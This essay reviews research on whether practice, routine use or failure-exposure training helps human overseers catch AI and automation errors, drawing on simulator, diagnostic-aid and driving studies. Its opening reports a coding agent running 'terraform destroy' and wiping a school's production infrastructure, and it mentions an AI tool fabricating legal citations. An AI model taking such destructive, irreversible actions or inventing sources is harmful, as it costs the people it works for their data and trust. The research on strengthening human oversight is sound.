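# Does rehearsing with an AI system make human overseers better or worse at catching its misbehaviour?

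## What counts as catching an AI's error, and what can practice change?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces or does, and step in when it goes wrong. A radiologist does this when confirming or overruling a diagnostic tool, as does a programmer who reads an agent's commands before letting them run. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Here, the overseer is the person who does the checking, and misbehaviour is any output or action that the overseer should reject, whether it is an honest error or something the system conceals.

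Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online school DataTalks.Club, was overseeing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while it updated a website. According to Fortune (2026), a small setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up live systems with ones that were safe to delete. Grigorev thought the agent was removing duplicates. Partway through, it displayed a message that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on record in Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev recalls that the plan "looked logical" because Terraform had created the resources, so he let the command run. It deleted the school's entire production infrastructure, including a database with years of course data. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff, and later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

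Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview about the incident. The agent had also stated what it was about to do, but the check still failed. Would more practice with the agent have helped?

Someone who works with an AI system for months sees some of its failures and learns where to look. But they also see it succeed hundreds of times, and each check that finds nothing makes checking seem less worthwhile. Research on training overseers has not settled which effect is stronger. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the benefits of training as apparently inconsistent. In an older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions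 prevent automation bias, in novices or in experts. Their evidence predates language models, and simple practice is much narrower than training built around a system's failures. Still, the review should lower anyone's confidence that experience alone fixes the problem.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough either. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a court for a filing containing citations made up by an AI tool. In its letter, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), the firm explained that its lawyers must complete two training modules before they get access to such tools, and that the training instructs them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Someone did not follow the policy, the firm's separate citation review missed the errors, and another firm found them. One filing cannot show that the training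 was useless, since nobody knows how many errors it prevented. But it illustrates a point Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) make about tests of AI skill in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, that knowing models invent things is different from catching an invention in one's own work under time pressure.

### Complacency, bias and overreliance

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. An editor has become complacent if they once looked up every reference an AI assistant supplied and now look up one in ten, although false ones are still common. This is true even if no false reference has got through yet.

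Automation bias means letting an automated recommendation replace one's own search and judgement, as when a doctor reads the software's diagnosis and stops considering others. It leads to omission errors and commission errors. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the autopilot gives no alert and a pilot fails to correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as Grigorev did. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a simulated engine fire from 1992 in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

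Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and defer to the machine anyway. Getting people to check more helps only with the weak kind, so practice has to teach something else to a person who has already read the altimeter and still believes the autopilot.

Overreliance means accepting AI output in cases where the person would have done better alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour rather than a feeling. Its example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite having the expertise to act differently. A novice who follows wrong advice on a question they would have got wrong anyway has made a commission error but has not given up a right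 answer. To tell these cases apart, some experiments record the person's own answer first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) did this and, where person and AI disagreed, counted how often people switched to the AI's answer when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) and how often they refused to switch when it was right (under-reliance). These rates leave out errors that person and AI shared from the start, so they don't measure the share of all faults that someone misses.

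### Oversight as signal detection

All of these terms describe accepting too much. An overseer can also reject too much, so a measure of good checking has to account for both. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose borrowing such a measure from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for decisions about uncertain evidence.

Signal detection theory assumes that every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty outputs tend to give more of it than sound ones, but the two sets overlap because sound outputs sometimes look odd and faulty ones sometimes look fine. In the simplest version, both form bell curves of equal width along a scale of suspiciousness. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person can tell faulty outputs from sound ones. It is the distance between the centres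 of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale beyond which the person calls an output faulty. Langer and colleagues use the term "response bias" for a person's tendency to require more or less evidence before doing so.

Two observable rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The catch rate (H) is the share of faults the overseer detects, and the false alarm rate (F) is the share of correct outputs the overseer rejects. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Studies of AI advice often use other names for the same outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, calls rejecting a faulty recommendation a "corrective override" and rejecting a correct one a "detrimental override".

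Suppose sound outputs centre on 0 and faulty outputs on 2, so that d′ = 2. With a neutral criterion halfway between them, at 1, the reviewer catches 84% of faults and wrongly rejects 16% of sound outputs. If only the criterion moves, one unit towards acceptance, to 2, the reviewer catches 50% of faults and wrongly rejects about 2% of sound outputs, despite being able to distinguish good from bad as well as before. The table adds three more reviewers, calculated the same way.

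| Reviewer | d′ | Criterion | Faults caught | Sound outputs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| More accepting | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| More suspicious | 2 | 0 | 98% | 50% |
| More sensitive | 3 | 1 | 98% | 16% |
| Neutral, but reads only half the outputs | 2 | 1 | 42% | 8% |

The suspicious reviewer and the sensitive one both catch 98% of faults. If a course raised the catch rate from 84% to 98%, we couldn't tell from that alone whether people had learned to recognise errors or had started rejecting half of everything. A higher catch rate is therefore weak evidence of better oversight unless the false alarm rate is reported too.

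The last row shows the effect of reduced effort. A reviewer who reads half the outputs and passes the rest unread has a catch rate of 42%. A researcher who put the two totals into the formula would get a d′ of about 1.2 and might conclude that the reviewer had lost skill, even though the reviewer still spots errors as well as before in the outputs they read. Practice can change sensitivity, the criterion or the effort spent on checking, and researchers need a record of what the person looked at to tell a change in effort from a change in the other two.

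A shift in criterion isn't automatically bad either. Among 1,000 outputs, 100 of them faulty, the neutral reviewer catches 34 more faults than the accepting one but wrongly rejects about 122 more sound outputs, or roughly 3.6 for each extra fault caught. Those extra rejections are worthwhile if the fault is a deleted database, but if it is a clumsy sentence in an internal memo, the accepting reviewer has the better policy. People do adjust their criterion to such consequences. The worry about routine experience is that the criterion drifts because nothing has gone wrong lately, even though a miss would do as much harm as before. The rarity of faults can also have an effect of its own.

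An overseer who rejects a faulty output out of general suspicion scores a hit without having found the fault. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore also counts "right-reason hits", where the overseer names the requirement that the output violated. The overseers in that study were language models, but the distinction applies just as well to people, particularly when they have to repair the fault after rejecting the output. Counting catches also requires deciding what a fault is, which is simple for a wrong date. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, and point out that this first requires choosing a standard of fairness. Two overseers with different standards could disagree about every case and each have perfect sensitivity by their own standard.

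Practice also has limits. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Training and feedback can help with noticing and interpreting, but not when the information is missing because the interface is poor or the AI hides what it did. An overseer who spots a problem also needs the authority and time to intervene.

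### Three kinds of familiarity

"Experience with the system" can mean several things, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

Routine use is ordinary work with a system that is nearly always right, such as a clinician's thousandth case with a reliable diagnostic tool. Reviewers get poor feedback because they often never learn that an output they approved was faulty. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of driving automation, describes a loop in which drivers see the automation perform well, come to trust it, and are then likely to watch the road less. On this account, routine use should lower effort and shift the criterion towards acceptance. It might still raise sensitivity if failures are frequent and visible enough to learn from.

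Failure exposure is training in which the learner meets real or staged failures of the system. The learner might work through cases that the diagnostic tool got wrong, or review code that contains planted faults, which are errors a trainer inserted on purpose. Trainers hope people will learn what this system's mistakes look like, which would raise sensitivity. But people may learn only that mistakes happen and become warier of everything, which would produce the result in the third row of the table.

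Unaided practice means doing the task without the AI system, to maintain the skill needed to check its output. For example, a pilot flies by hand, or a programmer writes a function without an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that extended use of AI for work people could do themselves can erode their skill, and an overseer who can no longer do the task has less to compare the output with. Unaided practice should protect sensitivity to errors that any competent person would see, but it doesn't teach overseers about the failures peculiar to a given AI.

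These are predictions, and a study of one kind of familiarity is poor evidence about another.

### What studies measure

Experiments on these questions mainly measure how much people trust the system, how much of the available information they check, how long they take, and how many errors they catch.

Trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect and the least informative about whether people catch errors. Someone can trust a system and still check it because the job demands it, or distrust it and accept its output unchecked at the end of a long shift. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* made an automated aid more reliable over time for one group and less reliable for another. People's dependence on the aid and their final performance rose or fell with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not change. An earlier experiment had found that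 trust did change. Ratings may also reflect how usable people find a system, since the two correlated strongly in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Even a rating that tracked reliability perfectly would be one number for the whole system, and catching errors requires telling its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

Self-assessments of skill have a similar weakness. Peh and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance.

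Records of what people checked are better, since they show whether someone opened the source document or the raw scan. These records measure effort, but not whether the person understood what they saw. A pilot who reads the altimeter and still defers to the autopilot will look diligent. Time is harder to interpret, because a reviewer who gets faster may have become more skilled or may have stopped reading.

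That leaves errors caught, measured together with false alarms. Overall accuracy combines the two, but it can favour someone who checks nothing. With 100 faults in 1,000 outputs, a person who accepts everything unread is right 900 times, while the neutral reviewer, who catches 84 of the faults, is right only about 841 times. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of studies that count agreement with an accurate AI as success, since people can score well by merely complying. They found 22 experiments that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Twenty of those tested novices, which leaves a gap in the evidence on professional overseers.

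Measuring a catch rate also requires knowing which outputs were faulty. Experimenters know this because they chose the materials. Hospitals and software companies have no record of the faults that everyone missed, so an overseer who caught one fault and missed nine can look the same as one who faced only one fault and caught it. To tell them apart, an organisation has to have someone independently re-examine the accepted work, or plant faults and count how many the overseer catches.

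## Does long, trouble-free use make people miss failures?

The best-known evidence that long, trouble-free use makes people miss failures comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). It reports two experiments in which 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer over four 30-minute sessions. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, and moved fuel between tanks to keep the main ones at the right level. Meanwhile, an automated routine monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. It missed some, and participants also had to catch those. The experimenters chose every fault, so they knew exactly which ones people missed.

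*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the procedure for an earlier version of the experiment, with 24 participants. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions pushed the pointer of one of four gauges away from its centre, at unpredictable intervals. If the automation detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. If it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks, but also told them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

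For some participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of the 16 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

In the 1993 experiments, after about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability did substantially worse than people whose automation had alternating reliability. According to a summary in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), a collection of US Navy research papers, people caught an average of about 32% of the automation's failures. The same people had caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges without help. In the 1992 version, the catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block with alternating reliability but stayed low throughout with constant reliability.

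### Why constant reliability did the harm

Among participants in the 1992 study whose aid had constant reliability, the aid's quality made no significant difference. Those whose aid missed seven malfunctions per block did about as badly as those whose aid missed two. The alternating aid caught 11.5 malfunctions per block on average, between the two constant levels, so neither the aid's average quality nor the number of failures can explain the gap between the constant and alternating groups.

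Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and every similar encounter reinforces that view. If an aid behaves the same way in every block, people can settle on an opinion of it and stop revising, even if the aid is mediocre, whereas an aid that keeps changing prevents this. The settled view also shifted slowly. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off entirely to simulate a catastrophic failure. People used to constant reliability then caught more failures than before, but still fewer than people used to variable reliability.

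An aid's quality may still matter. The 1992 report limits the finding to the two reliability levels it tested, both far below that of a working autopilot. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, though still fewer than without one.

The effect also depended on people having other things to do. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people caught failures very efficiently, and variation in reliability made no difference. The 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, therefore explains complacency mainly as a result of manual tasks competing with the automated one for attention. If this carries over to AI, an overseer who reviews an agent's work between their own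 meetings and deadlines is at more risk of complacency than one whose whole job is reviewing. Giving overseers fewer other duties could then help more than teaching them about complacency.

### How success could teach neglect

The usual explanation for the decline is that good performance raises trust, and people who trust a system check it less. Most of the checks they skip would have found nothing, so skipping them saves effort and does no harm. When a skipped check would have found something, they often never learn of it. They have saved effort and seen no harm, so they check a little less next time.

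In the flight simulation, the pointer returned to the centre as soon as participants pressed the correct key, so they knew they were right. If they missed a malfunction, the software fixed it after ten seconds without telling them. A participant could therefore miss two-thirds of the failures without knowing it. Many overseers of AI systems also don't find out about the failures they miss.

Other experiments support parts of the loop. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found in two studies that as a system's reliability rose, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. In the dissertation *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) also found that people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, were worse monitors overall.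 This fits the loop, but the link between trust and worse monitoring is a correlation. Reliability could raise trust and reduce checking separately, without trust causing people to check less.

Trust may be the weakest part of the explanation. According to a presentation hosted by the National Academies, the correlation between trusting automation and depending on it is positive but often low. People may also neglect a system without forming any opinion of it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simulated network of simple units that learns from experience. The network reproduced the basic complacency effect, the advantage of variable reliability, and the effect of task complexity. This suggests that gradual learning could be enough to make people complacent, because they lose the habit of looking at a gauge when looking has rarely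 been useful. If so, a campaign to make overseers less trusting could lower their trust ratings without changing how they check.

### Is it a mistake to check less?

These people may not have been complacent. If a system rarely fails and there is other work to do, it makes sense to check it rarely. The researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, quotes their complaint that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss a failure that happens while they are looking elsewhere, so a missed failure can't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to know how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

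How often an overseer should check a system's outputs depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Suppose a fraction p of outputs is faulty, a check takes c minutes and catches a fault with probability H, and a missed fault wastes L minutes. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worth making when p × H × L is greater than c. If a one-minute check catches 84% of faults and one output in 100 is faulty, the check is worth making when a missed fault would waste more than about two hours. If one in 1,000 is faulty, the threshold rises to about 20 hours. As a system improves, an overseer can reasonably stop checking its minor outputs, but it would have to improve enormously before they could stop checking commands that delete a database.

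*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. It calculates the best way to divide attention between the tasks and measures how far people fell short of it. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation did fall further short. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when it should have become less efficient if the loop fully explained their behaviour. The paper concludes that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency as the cause of their poor performance.

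The 32% catch rate applies only to malfunctions that the automation had already missed, so it understates how many the person and the automation catch together. If the automation caught 14 of 16 malfunctions and the person caught 32% of the other two, together they would catch about 92%, compared with a little over 75% for a person working alone. If the automation caught only 9 of 16, the total would be about 70%, and the person would have done better without it. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from two versions of the experiment, but it shows that an inattentive overseer with a good system can catch more malfunctions than an attentive person working alone, and can catch fewer with a poor system.

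Still, two of the 1992 results are hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. First, people whose aid alternated in reliability caught far more failures than people whose aid stayed constant, without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management. With 24 participants, a small drop in performance could have gone unnoticed, but the constant-reliability groups do not seem to have gained much in exchange for the failures they missed. Second, people whose aid missed seven malfunctions per block had much more reason to check it than people whose aid missed two, yet they caught no greater share. The alternating group's extra effort might be justified because each look at a changing system gives new information, but that doesn't explain why people with a consistently bad aid kept missing most of its failures.

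### More practice and more expertise

Although participants in these experiments had only minutes of training, the 2010 review concludes that the decline is not just a beginner's problem, because studies have found complacency in experts as well as novices. Morrison's collection includes a comparison of eight experienced pilots with twelve non-pilots. The pilots caught about 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves, and about 55% when the automation was doing it. They caught more than the non-pilots overall, but both groups showed the same pattern of decline, so expertise seems to have improved detection without preventing the decline.

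The comparison included only eight pilots, and their expertise was in flying. None had spent years learning where this particular automation went wrong. The comparison therefore provides evidence about skill at the underlying task, but little about long familiarity with one system.

At Banaras Hindu University, Singh, Tiwari and Singh varied familiarity with the automation directly by giving 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with it, after ten minutes of manual practice. The automation's reliability was low, moderate or high. High, unchanging reliability increased complacency. The researchers mention no benefit from the extra half-hour in their summary of the results, which is weak evidence that simple practice doesn't help. Half an hour is also a small difference compared with the months people spend with real systems.

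Bailey and Scerbo made failures very rare, which is closer to realistic conditions. They tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions while flying a manually controlled task and monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance declined further as people gained experience with the system. The decline was worse for displays that took more thought to monitor. This is the most direct evidence here that routine use itself harms monitoring. The finding about complexity is a bad sign for AI oversight, because reading a legal brief or a code change takes far more thought than reading a gauge.

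But someone who misses a failure in the third laboratory session may have learned to trust the system, or may just be bored with the experiment. The amount of prior success also doesn't always matter. In a diagnosis experiment discussed in the next section, seeing 20 correct diagnoses first made no significant difference compared with seeing 5. People may form their opinion of a system within the first few cases, as Langer's idea would suggest, so that later successes change little.

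### When the first failure comes

When an automated aid first fails after a long run of success, the kind of failure makes a large difference. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system. Some had an automated aid that gave perfect advice for several trials, then failed without warning. The advice disappeared for one group and was wrong for another. A control group never had an aid.

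People diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with less effort while the aid was correct. When the advice then disappeared, they took longer and became somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to complacency. Accuracy fell much further when the advice was wrong, a drop they attribute to automation bias.

This difference makes sense because people notice when advice is missing and know they have to do the work themselves, even if they are slow to start. Wrong advice looks just like the correct advice that came before it. Language models mostly fail in this second way, since they rarely give no answer. Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when they are less confident, but that would help only with errors the system makes when its confidence is low.

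### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Drivers who supervise cars that steer themselves face the same problem. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues describe a driver who can take hands and feet off the controls but must keep monitoring and take over when necessary.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers on a Swedish test track supervised a highly reliable automated Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag about three seconds ahead. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver. Of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves, 21 crashed even though they were looking at it.

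These drivers had received more help than most overseers get. All 76 had instructions about the system's limitations, and 60 of them had attended classroom training. They also got reminders if they looked away from the road too much. The reminders kept their eyes on the road, but Victor and colleagues found that neither reminders nor instructions prevented the crashes. The drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act, so they left it to the car. This resembles strong automation bias.

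Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed the same 76 drives in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, although the experimenters had told them otherwise. Some hit the obstacle without putting their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have affected their ratings. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the half-hour before the obstacle appeared, in which 70% of the drivers who later crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead.

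We can't tell from the experiment how much of this the 30 minutes of smooth driving caused, because every driver went through them. Some may already have believed that a modern Volvo would stop for an obstacle. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later with partial automation than when they drove manually, and most manual drivers responded proactively. That delay came from having automation switched on, and it may or may not grow with use.

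Interviews with people who use Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, give mixed evidence. One driver recalls not paying attention when first using the car, which is the opposite of gradually becoming complacent. Another describes forgetting to nudge the wheel during music or a phone call, after which the car beeped and made the driver take over. Such penalties for neglect could interrupt the loop, but interviews about remembered incidents can't show whether the effect lasts. That would require following the same drivers over weeks and months. The Swedish results also suggest a limit, since a car can penalise a driver for looking away, but not for looking at an obstacle and wrongly expecting the car to stop.

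### Handing the task back for ten minutes

If people stop checking because the machine always does the job, making them do it themselves now and then might help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in the flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. One group had to monitor the gauges without help for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the automation took over again. In another group, people got the task back only if they had been monitoring badly. The automation stayed on throughout for the control groups.

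For the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the automation's failures. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes. When the automation came back on, both caught significantly more failures than the control groups. In Morrison's collection, an account of this work with 18 non-pilots gives a catch rate of about 35% before the manual period and about 62% after it. Experienced pilots improved too. The gain is large for ten minutes of manual work, but 62% is still below the 75% or more that people caught without automation in the earlier experiment.

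The benefit faded with time. In a follow-up, the experimenters handed the task back once in the second session and once in the third, and performance stayed above its original level. Handing it back constantly might make performance worse. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, people could automate the joystick task for two minutes at a time, and in preliminary results those who switched more often performed worse. They may already have been struggling, so the result doesn't establish how often people can switch before their performance suffers.

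It is less clear why the manual block worked. Long use of AI may erode clinicians' skill over months, but the decline in the simulator appeared after about 20 minutes, so the manual block more likely restored attention or effort than a lost skill. The false alarm rates were also not published with the catch rates, so some of the improvement could be because people were more willing to press the key.

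During the ten minutes without automation, participants also had to find every malfunction themselves, and they got immediate feedback on each one they caught. When the automation was on, it fixed most malfunctions within seconds and left participants only the few it missed. The manual block therefore gave them both unaided practice and frequent reminders that things go wrong. An organisation that copied only the practice, by having its reviewers do a few fault-free tasks by hand, might not get the same result.

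## Does meeting a failure in training help people catch the next one?

The flight-simulator participants who took back the gauges for ten minutes got both practice at the task and a reminder that things go wrong. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology came closer to testing the reminder alone by letting people see an automated aid fail, then recording whether they caught its next failure.

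### The life-support task

The participants, all engineering students, supervised AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature by itself until something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or a sensor that gives false readings. Normally an alarm comes on and an automated aid names the cause. If the participant orders the right repair, the system recovers after 60 seconds. If not, the alarm stays red and the participant has to control the faulty part by hand until they find the right repair. Participants also have to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so they have to check the aid while doing other work.

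Participants can check a diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes. Each reading appears only when the participant clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. Every fault has its own symptoms, so two to four readings are enough to confirm or refute most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the participant also has to intervene in the system and watch the effect.

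AutoCAMS logs every click. The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to verify each diagnosis, and scored people on the share of those readings they opened before accepting it. This score measures effort separately from errors caught, which few studies of oversight do.

### The first wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports how people responded to a wrong diagnosis from an aid they had never seen fail. Of the 56 participants, 14 worked without an aid throughout. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault, and for some of them it also listed the necessary actions, or carried them out once the participant agreed. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 people followed it. The aid's extra functions made no significant difference to how many people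 did so. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

The people who followed the wrong diagnosis had probably not lost the ability to catch it. When the experimenters took the aid away after two hours, participants diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. The only sign of lost skill was that people whose aid had carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level steady, while everyone else had improved.

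The aid was still worth having. When it was right, its users ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for people working alone. If 43% of users follow a wrong diagnosis, people would do better without the aid only if it was wrong more than about one time in five. So training should aim to reduce that 43% while keeping the benefit of a good aid.

### What an experience adds to a warning

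The Berlin researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should check its diagnoses. They varied whether people had also seen it fail.

In one experiment with 24 people, some met false diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training and the others were only warned. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that people who had met false diagnoses later checked the aid more thoroughly. Not all of them checked fully, and according to Manzey and colleagues, about a fifth of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one.

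Bahner and colleagues then tested a different kind of failure, in which the aid missed a fault and no alarm came on. To catch the fault, participants had to check the readings when nothing seemed wrong. During an hour of training, one group's aid missed two of ten faults, while the other group's aid caught all ten. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

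At the first miss, 80% of the people who had only had a warning failed to respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had met misses in training. The analysis included only 23 people, and these percentages correspond to about 8 people in 10 and 2 in 11. But the click records support the result. In the two minutes before each earlier fault, the people who had met misses opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others.

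These people had to write down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute block of training the experimenter told them how well they had done, so anyone who had overlooked a miss found out about it. But in the flight simulation, the software silently fixed whatever people missed. People may learn much less from a failure that nobody points out, so the feedback could be an essential part of the training.

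The largest of these experiments tested the effect of a single early wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, divided 88 people into four groups of 22. In two groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. In all four, the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many people followed that final diagnosis.

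| Had the aid been wrong earlier? | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| Total | 6 of 44 (13.6%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) |

A single early failure cut the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. The effect is large, but it is based on 11 errors. If one more person in the early-failure groups had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Exposure also increased checking in the earlier experiment with false diagnoses, so I would be surprised if the benefit were pure chance, but I am much less sure of its size.

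Reichenbach and colleagues report two other results that make it unlikely that the early failure simply made people suspicious of everything. In the groups that saw 20 correct diagnoses, people who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for people who had not. Of the 77 people who caught the final error, 73 could recall all the necessary readings they had checked, so most of them seem to have had good grounds for rejecting the diagnosis. However, the paper does not report how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so there is no false alarm rate to compare.

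These experiments show that people who have been warned, and have even practised checking, can still gain a lot from seeing the system fail. They don't show that warnings are useless, because everyone in them had been warned. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That is right if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some people followed wrong diagnoses whatever their training. But training that includes failures seems able to make such errors rarer.

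### How much failure is enough?

In the experiment with missed faults, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared by the second miss. Of the people who had only had a warning, 22% overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had met misses in training. By then the warning-only group had also met one miss, during the test, and they seem to have learned about as much from it as the others had from two misses in training.

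If so, much of the value of failure exposure comes from letting people meet their first failure when it does no harm. A company whose coding agent might delete a database would gain a lot from that, but the gain would be smaller where an agent makes small, visible mistakes every day, because ordinary work already exposes people to failures. The best candidates for training are failures that are rare, serious and hard to see.

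Meeting more failures in training does not necessarily help more. In an experiment on a related simulation, 40 people trained for three hours with a system that was either always right or right only half the time. The two groups later differed little in performance or complacency. People who train with a constantly failing system may learn that this particular system is poor, then drop that opinion when they get a better system. No experiment described here compared one failure with three or ten while keeping everything else the same, so we don't know how many an overseer needs.

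It is also unclear how long the lesson lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in the aid before every half-hour block. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But people who had met the failure went on opening nearly all the necessary readings for the whole two hours, even as they came to trust the aid again, and they did not take significantly longer over it. Trust ratings alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the lesson was wearing off.

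In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people who received immediate feedback still did not adjust their trust as an automated aid's reliability changed.

The Berlin data contain one hint that a long run of success slowly undoes the lesson of an earlier failure. Both people who followed a wrong diagnosis despite an earlier failure did so after 20 correct diagnoses, and nobody did so after 5. Two errors are far too few to establish a trend.

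### A lesson about one kind of failure

In the experiment with missed alarms, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the final fault, and 74% of the participants followed it. Those who had met missed alarms in training did no better than the others. They had not checked the earlier diagnoses more carefully either, as both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings on average. Meeting missed alarms in training had taught participants to look for faults when the alarm was silent, but not to question the aid's diagnosis when the alarm went off.

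In the earlier experiment, people who had encountered false diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully afterwards, but they didn't look at the system any more often while the aid reported nothing wrong. Each kind of failure improved only the kind of checking that would have caught it.

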